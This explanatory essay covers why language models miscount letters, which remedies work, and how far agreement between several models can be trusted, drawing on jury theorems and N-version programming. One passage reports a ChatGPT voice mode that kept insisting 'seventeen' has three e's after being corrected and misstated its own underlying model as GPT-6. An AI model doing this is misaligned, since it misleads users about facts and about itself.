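The seahorse case has at least three causes, and it makes little sense to single out one as the real cause. Data probably create the belief that a seahorse emoji exists, the output layer turns that belief into a particular wrong emoji, and writing one token after another allows the model to keep correcting itself. The reversal curse is simpler. It needs both next-token prediction and training text that states a fact in only one order. Changing either the objective or the data will have an effect, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

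Calling a failure architectural, in the strong sense, means that the architecture can't do the task however it is trained. Supporting that claim requires a proof that applies to inputs of the size in question, or at least repeated failure after training on plenty of good examples, with several tokenizers and prompts. The claim is false if any network of the same design does the task in one pass, as happened with four-digit multiplication.

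The weaker claim is that an architecture makes an error more likely under ordinary training. To support it, researchers would have to train different architectures several times each, on the same text with the same tokenizer and objective, and find that the error is consistently more common with some architectures than others. Predicting from the mechanism which inputs will cause the error would also help. We have no such comparison for the car wash and seahorse emoji questions, and models of broadly similar design already give different answers to both.

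## Do the models of 2026 still make these errors, and what removes them?

The strongest language models now rarely miscount letters if they reason in writing before they answer. Voice assistants and fast modes, which answer at once, still make the mistake. Most of the public evidence is viral posts, which can prove that an error still happens but not how often. If a chatbot gets a question wrong once in a thousand attempts and a million people try it, about a thousand of them will get a wrong answer they can post.

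### Strawberry, cranberry, Google and seventeen

On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three. One posted a reply that counted only one r, and 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports the same wrong answer from repeated attempts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 counted three r's in "strawberry" but two in "cranberry". Both articles raise the suspicion that OpenAI hard-coded answers to the famous questions, but their only evidence is that ChatGPT still gets similar questions wrong.

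In May, someone filmed ChatGPT and Claude both miscounting the l's in "Google" as two instead of one. So few counts are plausible that the match could easily be a coincidence. The video may also be weak evidence about the models of 2026. Willison (2026) notes that until July, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. If the video used voice mode, ChatGPT's answer came from an old model.

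OpenAI replaced that voice model with GPT-Live on 8 July. In September, a comedian who goes by Husk filmed the new voice mode counting the e's in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled the word correctly letter by letter, and kept answering three after he told it there were four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the voice mode described its underlying model as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee told Husk that it was running GPT-Live-1, an older model that can pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so here.

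Husk later asked an animated AI tutor the same question, and Upworthy's *Comedian Husk asks his AI tutor how many ‘E’s are in ‘seventeen.’* reports that it also answered three. But the tutor first spelled the word S-E-V-E-E-N, which does have three e's. The two systems may therefore have reached the same wrong number in different ways, although the tutor still answered three after spelling the word correctly.

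### Tests with more than one attempt

The blogger minimaxir (2025) asked ten models the strawberry question 100 times each in August 2025. Nine were right every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two or four. He then asked 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry". Most models were still right every time, but GPT-5 Chat, the version without a separate reasoning stage, often answered three instead of two.

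OpenAI's chief executive had blamed some early failures of GPT-5 on a broken router, the component that decides whether a question goes to a reasoning model. A broken router can't explain this result, because minimaxir got the same errors when he called GPT-5 Chat directly. Another user got three b's even after formatting "blueberry" so that some of its letters became separate tokens.

*SubTokenTest* is much broader. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SUBTOKENTEST*, gave nine models 1,700 questions from ten practical tasks that depend on single characters but need little other reasoning. In one task, the model receives a log of keystrokes, including backspaces, and has to write the final text. In another, it has to find five stones in a row on a Gomoku board drawn with characters. These are some of the results, with o4-mini tested at two levels of reasoning effort:

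| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Mask digits in phone and card numbers | 54% | 96% | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Judge diagonal lines in Gomoku | 30% | 81% | 94% | 42% | 97% |
| Restore a text with altered characters | 70% | 77% | 91% | 20% | 47% |
| Write and read Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30% | 43% | 40% | 14% | 38% |
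| Draw a table with aligned columns | 41% | 24% | 36% | 34% | 59% |

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3 and trained it to reason at length, so most of the difference between those two columns probably comes from reasoning. R1 used a hundred times as many tokens as V3 on the keystroke tasks. The two o4-mini columns are a cleaner comparison because they show the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. With more effort, its score on the diagonal lines rose from 42% to 97%, and its token use per Gomoku question rose from about 2,100 to 13,000.

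Hou and colleagues write that large reasoning models consistently beat their ordinary counterparts, but V3 did better than R1 on the aligned tables. GPT-4, which also doesn't reason first, restored altered texts correctly 79% of the time, more often than R1 or o4-mini.

The low scores on ciphers partly reflect strict marking. GPT-5 got only 40% of the answers exactly right, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each character right, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a 100-character text. Reasoning has made errors on single characters much rarer, but long answers are still unreliable.

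The newest model in the test is GPT-5, from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

### When more reasoning helps

Reasoning also helps models count things in long inputs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Gemma model on long lists of records, with 300 questions for each task and mode:

| Task | Qwen, no reasoning | Qwen, reasoning | Gemma, no reasoning | Gemma, reasoning |
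|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the records in a category | 32% | 96% | 30% | 62% |
| Find the record at a given position | 13% | 98% | 26% | 78% |

Without reasoning, the two models were about equally bad at counting categories. With reasoning, Qwen made almost no errors, while Gemma still got more than a third of the counts wrong and generally did worse as the true count rose. The scoring program couldn't read sixteen of Gemma's answers, but that accounts for at most five percentage points of its error rate. The two modes also had different instructions and output limits, so reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

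Small models gain less from reasoning. In Hou and colleagues' test, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning did worse than the ordinary Qwen model on most tasks. They also made this model reason about DNA and protein sequences for a fixed number of tokens, cutting it off at the limit and inserting "Wait" if it was about to stop early. Its answers improved as the number of tokens rose to about 2,000, then got worse.

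This result shouldn't worry users of stronger models much. The small model never got any of these sequences exactly right in the main test, so it had little ability that longer reasoning could improve. On the same task, o4-mini's score rose from 86% to 98% when its reasoning grew from about 1,400 tokens to 3,800.

### How far each remedy reaches

Training on a famous question is the narrowest remedy, because it can fix "strawberry" and leave "cranberry" unchanged. Training on many different words should generalise better, since the model has to learn how its tokens are spelled. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this training the leading models have had.

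Spelling a word out before counting its letters works for any word the model can spell. It turns a few tokens, which hide the letters, into a list of letters the model can read. In minimaxir's test, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote out b-l-u-e-b-e-r-r-y, checked the letters and then gave the right number.

However, it matters whether the model spells the word before or after it gives a count. GPT-5 Chat usually began by stating that "blueberry" had three b's, and then spelled it. In one answer it wrote "blueberrby", which does have three b's and so matched the number it had already given. Sometimes the spelling led it to correct the number instead. The voice mode that counted the e's in "seventeen" also gave its number first, and it kept answering three even after the word was spelled correctly. The spelling had exposed the individual letters, so the tokenizer can't be the whole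 reason for the repeated error.

A chain of thought helps with more tasks than spelling out words does, because the model can choose steps that suit the problem, such as going through a board cell by cell. But it helps with letters only if the model uses it to examine them. When gpt-oss-20b got "blueberry" wrong, its chain of thought contained only a guess that the answer was probably 1 and a discussion of whether to add an explanation.

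Running code removes the counting error almost completely. In Python, the expression "cranberry".count("r") gives 3. The model doesn't need to know how its tokens are spelled, because its output is converted to ordinary characters before the program runs. The same line works for a word of any length, and a short program can also compare decimals or keep track of who is in which room. But code can't supply a fact that the model fails to recall, or make it notice that the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

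The model also has to detect when it should run code. A reader commenting on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* argues that this takes dedicated training, and that companies probably give letter counting low priority. That is only an opinion, but detecting the need for code is the weak point, because a question about one short word looks too easy to need a program.

Sending the question to a stronger model has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the voice model handles the conversation and delegates work that needs search or deeper reasoning to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. This can help a lot. *One model talks another one thinks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live-1 with high reasoning effort scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice mode. But the "seventeen"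 case shows that the stronger model can't help if the voice model doesn't delegate to it. The voice model didn't hand the question over even after Husk objected repeatedly, and the OpenAI employee conceded that Husk had a point about this.

A system can also lose accuracy after it delegates. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a voice assistant in which GPT-5 worked out the answer and a faster Llama model put it into speech. The assistant did better than ordinary voice models but still well below GPT-5 in text, partly because the spoken answers weren't always faithful to GPT-5's reasoning.

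### Why one fixed question can hide the weakness

A famous question stops being a useful test once developers train on it. Suppose a model that can count letters in any word gets "strawberry" right 99% of the time, while a model that can't is right 30% of the time. A correct answer is then more than three times as likely to come from the first model. If the second model is trained on the question until it also reaches 99%, a correct answer no longer helps to tell them apart, even though the second model is still as bad at other words as before.

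As with the car-wash question, this can happen without a deliberate fix, through what people post about it. It can also happen to every company's models at once, so that they all give the same answer for "strawberry" but remain unreliable on words nobody has posted about.

GPT-5 Chat may have made its error for the same reason, having learned that the answer to a question about letters in a berry is three. That would account for the three b's in "blueberry", but not for ChatGPT's answers of one and two in April for "cranberry", where three was correct. GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.5 are different models, so the explanation could still hold for one of them.

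Models that have memorised the answer to a puzzle can get an altered version wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested this with 149 altered versions of well-known puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, solving 60% of them, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, solved 30%. The difference was smaller between Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning (54%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without it (46%), and the older Claude model solved 25 puzzles that the newer one missed. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference.

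A fair test of letter counting therefore needs many randomly chosen words, or strings that aren't words, with several attempts at each. "Cranberry" was a good test in April 2026, but it probably won't remain one for long.

### What still goes wrong

The strongest models now rarely miscount letters when they reason. The best models in Lee's test also followed long series of room swaps without a mistake. There is less evidence on decimals. Writing 9.9 as 9.90 should make it clear that it is larger than 9.11, but a model that reasons won't necessarily do this. The Qwen model, for example, mistakenly compared 11 with 8 in its written reasoning.

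Reasoning is less effective when the model misses a fact or an unstated condition. Leading models that reason before answering can still fail to recall a fact they have stored, and in April GPT-5.5 still recommended walking to the car wash.

Fast modes can still make most of these errors, and voice modes are probably the worst affected. On competition mathematics, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 74.8% right in text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime got 6.1%. On factual questions, the figures were 48.3% and 27.4%. They didn't test letter counting, and the two models differ in more than speech. But they suggest a reason for the gap that also fits "seventeen". A text model can draft and revise before it answers, while a voice model has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said.

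Some developers acknowledge these errors. Nuance Labs released Emma, a talking video avatar, in November 2026. According to Creative Bloq's *Think you’re talking to an AI bot?*, the company lists mistakes in counting letters among Emma's limitations.

How much reasoning users get can also depend on what they pay. GPT-Live-1 mini, the default voice model for free ChatGPT accounts, could delegate only to GPT-5.5 Instant at launch, so even questions it correctly chose to delegate would not have reached OpenAI's reasoning model.

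## How much is a unanimous answer worth?

Most people would trust an answer more if five assistants gave it than if only one did. That makes sense if the assistants make their mistakes independently. If they share a weakness, the other four may add little, and adding models beyond a certain number can even make a unanimous answer less likely to be right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

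P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of right votes, the sum covers every k above n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Adding voters raises P toward 1 if p is above one half and lowers P if p is below one half. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 94% with thirteen.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they don't influence one another or share any outside influence, and each picks exactly one of two options. The independence assumption is the main problem for language models, since the surveys of error agreement found that models often choose the same wrong answer.

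With independent voters, the value of a vote depends only on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula for a majority that wins by d votes:

P(majority right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

With p = 0.7, an 8–6 vote is right 84.5% of the time and a 5–0 vote 98.6%. The formula depends only on the margin, so a 52–47 vote is also right 98.6% of the time. This would be a poor rule for language models, because five models that agree may all have the same weakness, while a 52–47 split shows that the models don't all share one.

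### Counting effective votes

A common way to allow for shared errors is to calculate how many independent votes a group of models is worth. Score each vote 1 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong. With independent voters, the share of right votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the votes have an average correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is therefore

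effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent votes. The effective number of votes never exceeds 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand models would count as fewer than two.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the majority's accuracy from the effective number of votes, using a normal approximation. For five models that are each right 70% of the time, it gives 84% if they are independent and 71% if r = 0.5. The approximation is rough for so few votes (it gives 67% for a single model, not 70%), but most of the benefit of voting is clearly lost at r = 0.5.

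*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. Five of them would have counted as about 2.0.

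The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped.

Some of these errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 votes.

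The effective number of votes doesn't measure how often a unanimous answer is wrong. It also doesn't distinguish between two models that give the same wrong answer and two that give different wrong answers. In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, but the figures imply that they all gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them. To estimate the value of a unanimous answer, we need a model of how identical wrong answers arise.

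### When every model has the same blind spot

Suppose that on a share c of questions, all the models give the same wrong answer. On the rest, each model is right with probability p, independently of the others. Models that err independently can also happen to pick the same wrong answer, but with more than a few models this is rare enough to ignore. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is then

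P(right if unanimous) = (1 − c)pⁿ / ((1 − c)pⁿ + c)

These are the results for 1,000 questions with p = 0.9 and c = 0.02:

| Models | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 714 | 20 | 97% |
| 5 | 579 | 20 | 97% |
| 10 | 342 | 20 | 94% |
| 20 | 119 | 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Adding models leaves the number of unanimous wrong answers at 20, because every model fails on the questions in the blind spot, but it reduces the number of unanimous right answers, because each extra model may get an ordinary question wrong. If all twenty models agree, that is some evidence that the question falls in the blind spot, since they would agree on only 12% of ordinary questions.

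A small group is still better than a single model, which would be right 88% of the time in this example. Unanimity is most reliable here with three models. But a majority vote gets more accurate as more models join, because a few errors don't change the result. The majority of twenty models would be right on almost all of the 980 ordinary questions. In this simplified example, an 18–2 vote would also be more trustworthy than a 20–0 vote, since any disagreement rules out the blind spot.

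The effective number of votes does not reveal this problem. In the example, the correlation between the models' errors is only 0.15, so five models count as 3.1 votes and twenty as 5.1. The larger group looks better by that measure, even though its unanimous answers are wrong more often.

Real questions are not all equally hard, however. If every model always gets a share e of the questions right, the formula becomes

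P(right if unanimous) = (e + (1 − e − c)pⁿ) / (e + (1 − e − c)pⁿ + c)

As the number of models grows, pⁿ shrinks towards zero and the chance that a unanimous answer is right approaches e/(e + c). If half of the questions are easy and the other numbers stay the same, that chance is 97.5% with five models, 96.5% with twenty and 96.2% in the limit. Easy questions therefore prevent the collapse in the table, but adding models can't raise the chance to 99%.

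Kohli's results suggest that easy questions are common. If the nine models had erred independently, all of them would have been right on about 3% of the items, but all nine were right on 29%. They all gave the same wrong answer on a tenth as many items, so about 9% of their unanimous answers were wrong. In Kohli's simulation of independent voting, only about one in 5,000 unanimous answers is wrong.

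### Witnesses who agree too well

The idea that unanimous evidence can be suspicious is much older than language models. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups. They assumed that half of the suspects are guilty, and that a witness normally identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that each witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

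With these numbers, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls. A long series of unanimous identifications is so unlikely in a fair line-up that bias becomes the better explanation, and a biased line-up gives no information about guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to condemn him. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court had to wait until the next day in case someone found new points in the defendant's favour. But the calculation shows that the rule could also have protected defendants from a biased trial.

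Both this analysis and the blind-spot calculation assume that no model ever escapes the shared failure. If each model instead has a probability s of escaping it, unanimous wrong answers also become rarer as models are added. A unanimous answer then becomes more reliable with more models if s is larger than 1 − p, the chance of a slip on an ordinary question. With s = 0.2 and the earlier values of p and c, a unanimous answer would be right 98.9% of the time with five models and 99.8% with twenty.

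### Programs written by different people

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and compares their outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways used a similar system that turned the signals red when the outputs of two programs differed. These systems are safe only if the programs rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

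*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program had to process simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Every program first had to pass 200 test cases, then ran on the same million cases.

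The programs were reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), there would have been about 127 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

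Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and three of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that their own experiment had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics' experiment had counted faults in the code and hadn't tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics took part in that experiment, and it reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's.

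Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected that a group of programs produces a wrong result only if their errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it can't produce any result, which is reasonable for an aircraft. The difference between failing together and giving the same wrong answer matters more to someone who compares chatbots. But in the experiment, programs that failed together probably did give the same wrong answer in most cases. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no outputs, and holding a separate vote on each output gave the same results as before. If a majority is wrong on a yes-or-no output, those programs have all given the same wrong answer.

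Voting still helped a lot. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and the average group of three on about 40. Given the individual failure rates, groups of three would have failed on about one case in a million if the programs had failed independently.

### Why independent work doesn't produce independent errors

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

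P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what we would expect if failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so programs then fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose nobody fails on 90% of inputs, and each programmer has a 10% chance of getting any given one of the remaining inputs wrong. The average program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Independence would predict that two programs both fail on 0.01% of all inputs, but the actual figure is 0.1%.

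The blind-spot calculation is an extreme case of this model, where θ is 1 on a small share of inputs. The variance term also includes the ordinary differences in difficulty that complicated the surveys of language models.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficult inputs:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

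The covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under method A are easy under method B, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example above, they would never fail together if the two methods failed on entirely different inputs. This is the best theoretical argument for combining models of different design, but it works only if the designs have different weaknesses.

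In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding agents with 23 models from several companies, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of initial test as in 1986, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

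Most of these failures had one cause. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. In 87 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

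Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That drop overstates how much voting helped a typical program, because a single program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting was very good at correcting that program's failures, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs had made. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

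### Making agreement more informative

To expose a blind spot, at least one check has to be able to avoid it. Four kinds of check are available:

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| A model of a different design | those caused by the part that differs, such as the tokenizer | those learned from the same text |
| A calculator or code | wrong letter counts, arithmetic and long series of steps | missing facts and unstated conditions |
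| A respelled or reformatted question | those that depend on tokens or wording | false beliefs that survive rewording |
| Test questions with known answers | any error that is common in the test | errors on kinds of question that the test leaves out |

In theory, one different model can be worth more than many similar ones. In the earlier five-model example, a unanimous answer was right 96.7% of the time. Adding a sixth model with the same blind spot would lower that figure to 96.3%, while adding one that shared only half of the blind spot would raise it to 98.1%, even if it were no better on ordinary questions.

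Choosing models from different companies doesn't seem to be enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's test, the average correlation between errors was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven counted as 1.9 votes, which was fewer than the original nine models had counted as.

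Simply Curious' *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* describes an informal experiment with similar results. The blogger gave 1,000 science questions to small models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 72% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Tempting options probably account for part of this, but at least one shared error looks like a common misconception. All four models answered that vinegar and baking soda get warmer when they react, although the mixture gets colder.

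Adding a model with a different design is more promising for particular errors. For example, a masked diffusion model could catch errors caused by the reversal curse, and a byte-level model could catch spelling errors. There is little evidence yet on how often this avoids identical wrong answers, and it offers little protection against a misconception that is common in the training text.

A calculator or a short program is a better check wherever it applies, but the system must use it at the right time. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that called on a symbolic verifier, a program that checks logic exactly, only when five models split 3–2. This saves effort and makes sense if the verifier has just one vote, since one vote can't overturn a 5–0 result. But when all five models make the same error, the result is 5–0, so this system would never check it. To catch such errors,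 the verifier has to run on some unanimous answers too and be able to overrule them.

Respelling a question can reveal errors that depend on tokens or format. A user could separate the letters of "strawberry" with hyphens, or write 9.9 as 9.90. The right answer stays the same, so if the model's answer changes, at least one of its answers was wrong. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model can repeat the same error under any wording.

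General rewording does little to reduce shared mistakes. Kohli tried a different prompt, a different order of the answer labels and more randomness in sampling, and the nine models still counted as about 2.2 votes. When the models reasoned step by step, the figure fell to 1.9. The blogger also found that rewording the science questions left the mistakes mostly unchanged. Translating them into Chinese, Hindi or Spanish changed which questions a model missed, but when a model missed the same question in two languages, it chose the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

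*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) had more success by varying the information it gave a model. It ran one multimodal model in three ways, each with different input, to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. The majority answer was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single run. When two particular runs both identified a speaker as a member of the public, they were right 93% of the time, but requiring both to agree missed more of the real ones. Giving a model different information probably helps more than rewording the same information.

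When the model tends to give a standard answer to a question, a better test is to make a small edit that changes the right answer, as with the five-legged dogs and the paired questions about errands.

Testing on questions with known answers is the most general check, because it directly measures how often unanimous answers are wrong, but it takes a lot of questions. If none of 300 unanimous answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level). Showing that it's below 0.1% takes about 3,000 unanimous answers without a mistake. For software that lives depend on, the acceptable failure rate can be one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs of this kind fail independently.

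The test also has to contain the right kinds of question. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* distinguishes models that fail together on all questions from models that fail together on a vulnerable subgroup. Suppose ten of a test's 1,000 questions involve counting letters. If the models gave the same wrong answer to each of the ten, the overall rate of unanimous errors would rise by only one percentage point, even though their agreement on letter counts would be worthless. The questions should also be new to the models.

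### When agreement deserves trust

Agreement is still useful. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and 63.1% of those where at least one disagreed. Someone with time to check only some of the answers would therefore catch more errors by starting with the items the models disagreed on. These made up 68% of the items and contained about 90% of the majority's errors.

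Voting also protects users who don't know which model is best. Kohli's majority was no better than the best model, but it was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average one. To identify the best model in advance, a user would need test questions with known answers, and the best model for one kind of question may not be the best for another. In the blogger's experiment, at least one of the four models was right on 78% of the questions, compared with 64% for the best single model, but the voting methods the blogger tried couldn't reliably pick out the right answer.

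A unanimous answer is therefore more trustworthy for some kinds of question than for others. For well-known facts, the models might all be right on 95% of questions and share a wrong answer on 0.1%. The limit e/(e + c) is then 99.9%, and asking several models works well for catching an occasional slip. If the same models counted letters without writing out steps, they might all be right on 30% of the words and all give the same wrong number for another 30%. A unanimous count would then be no more likely to be right than wrong, however many models were asked.
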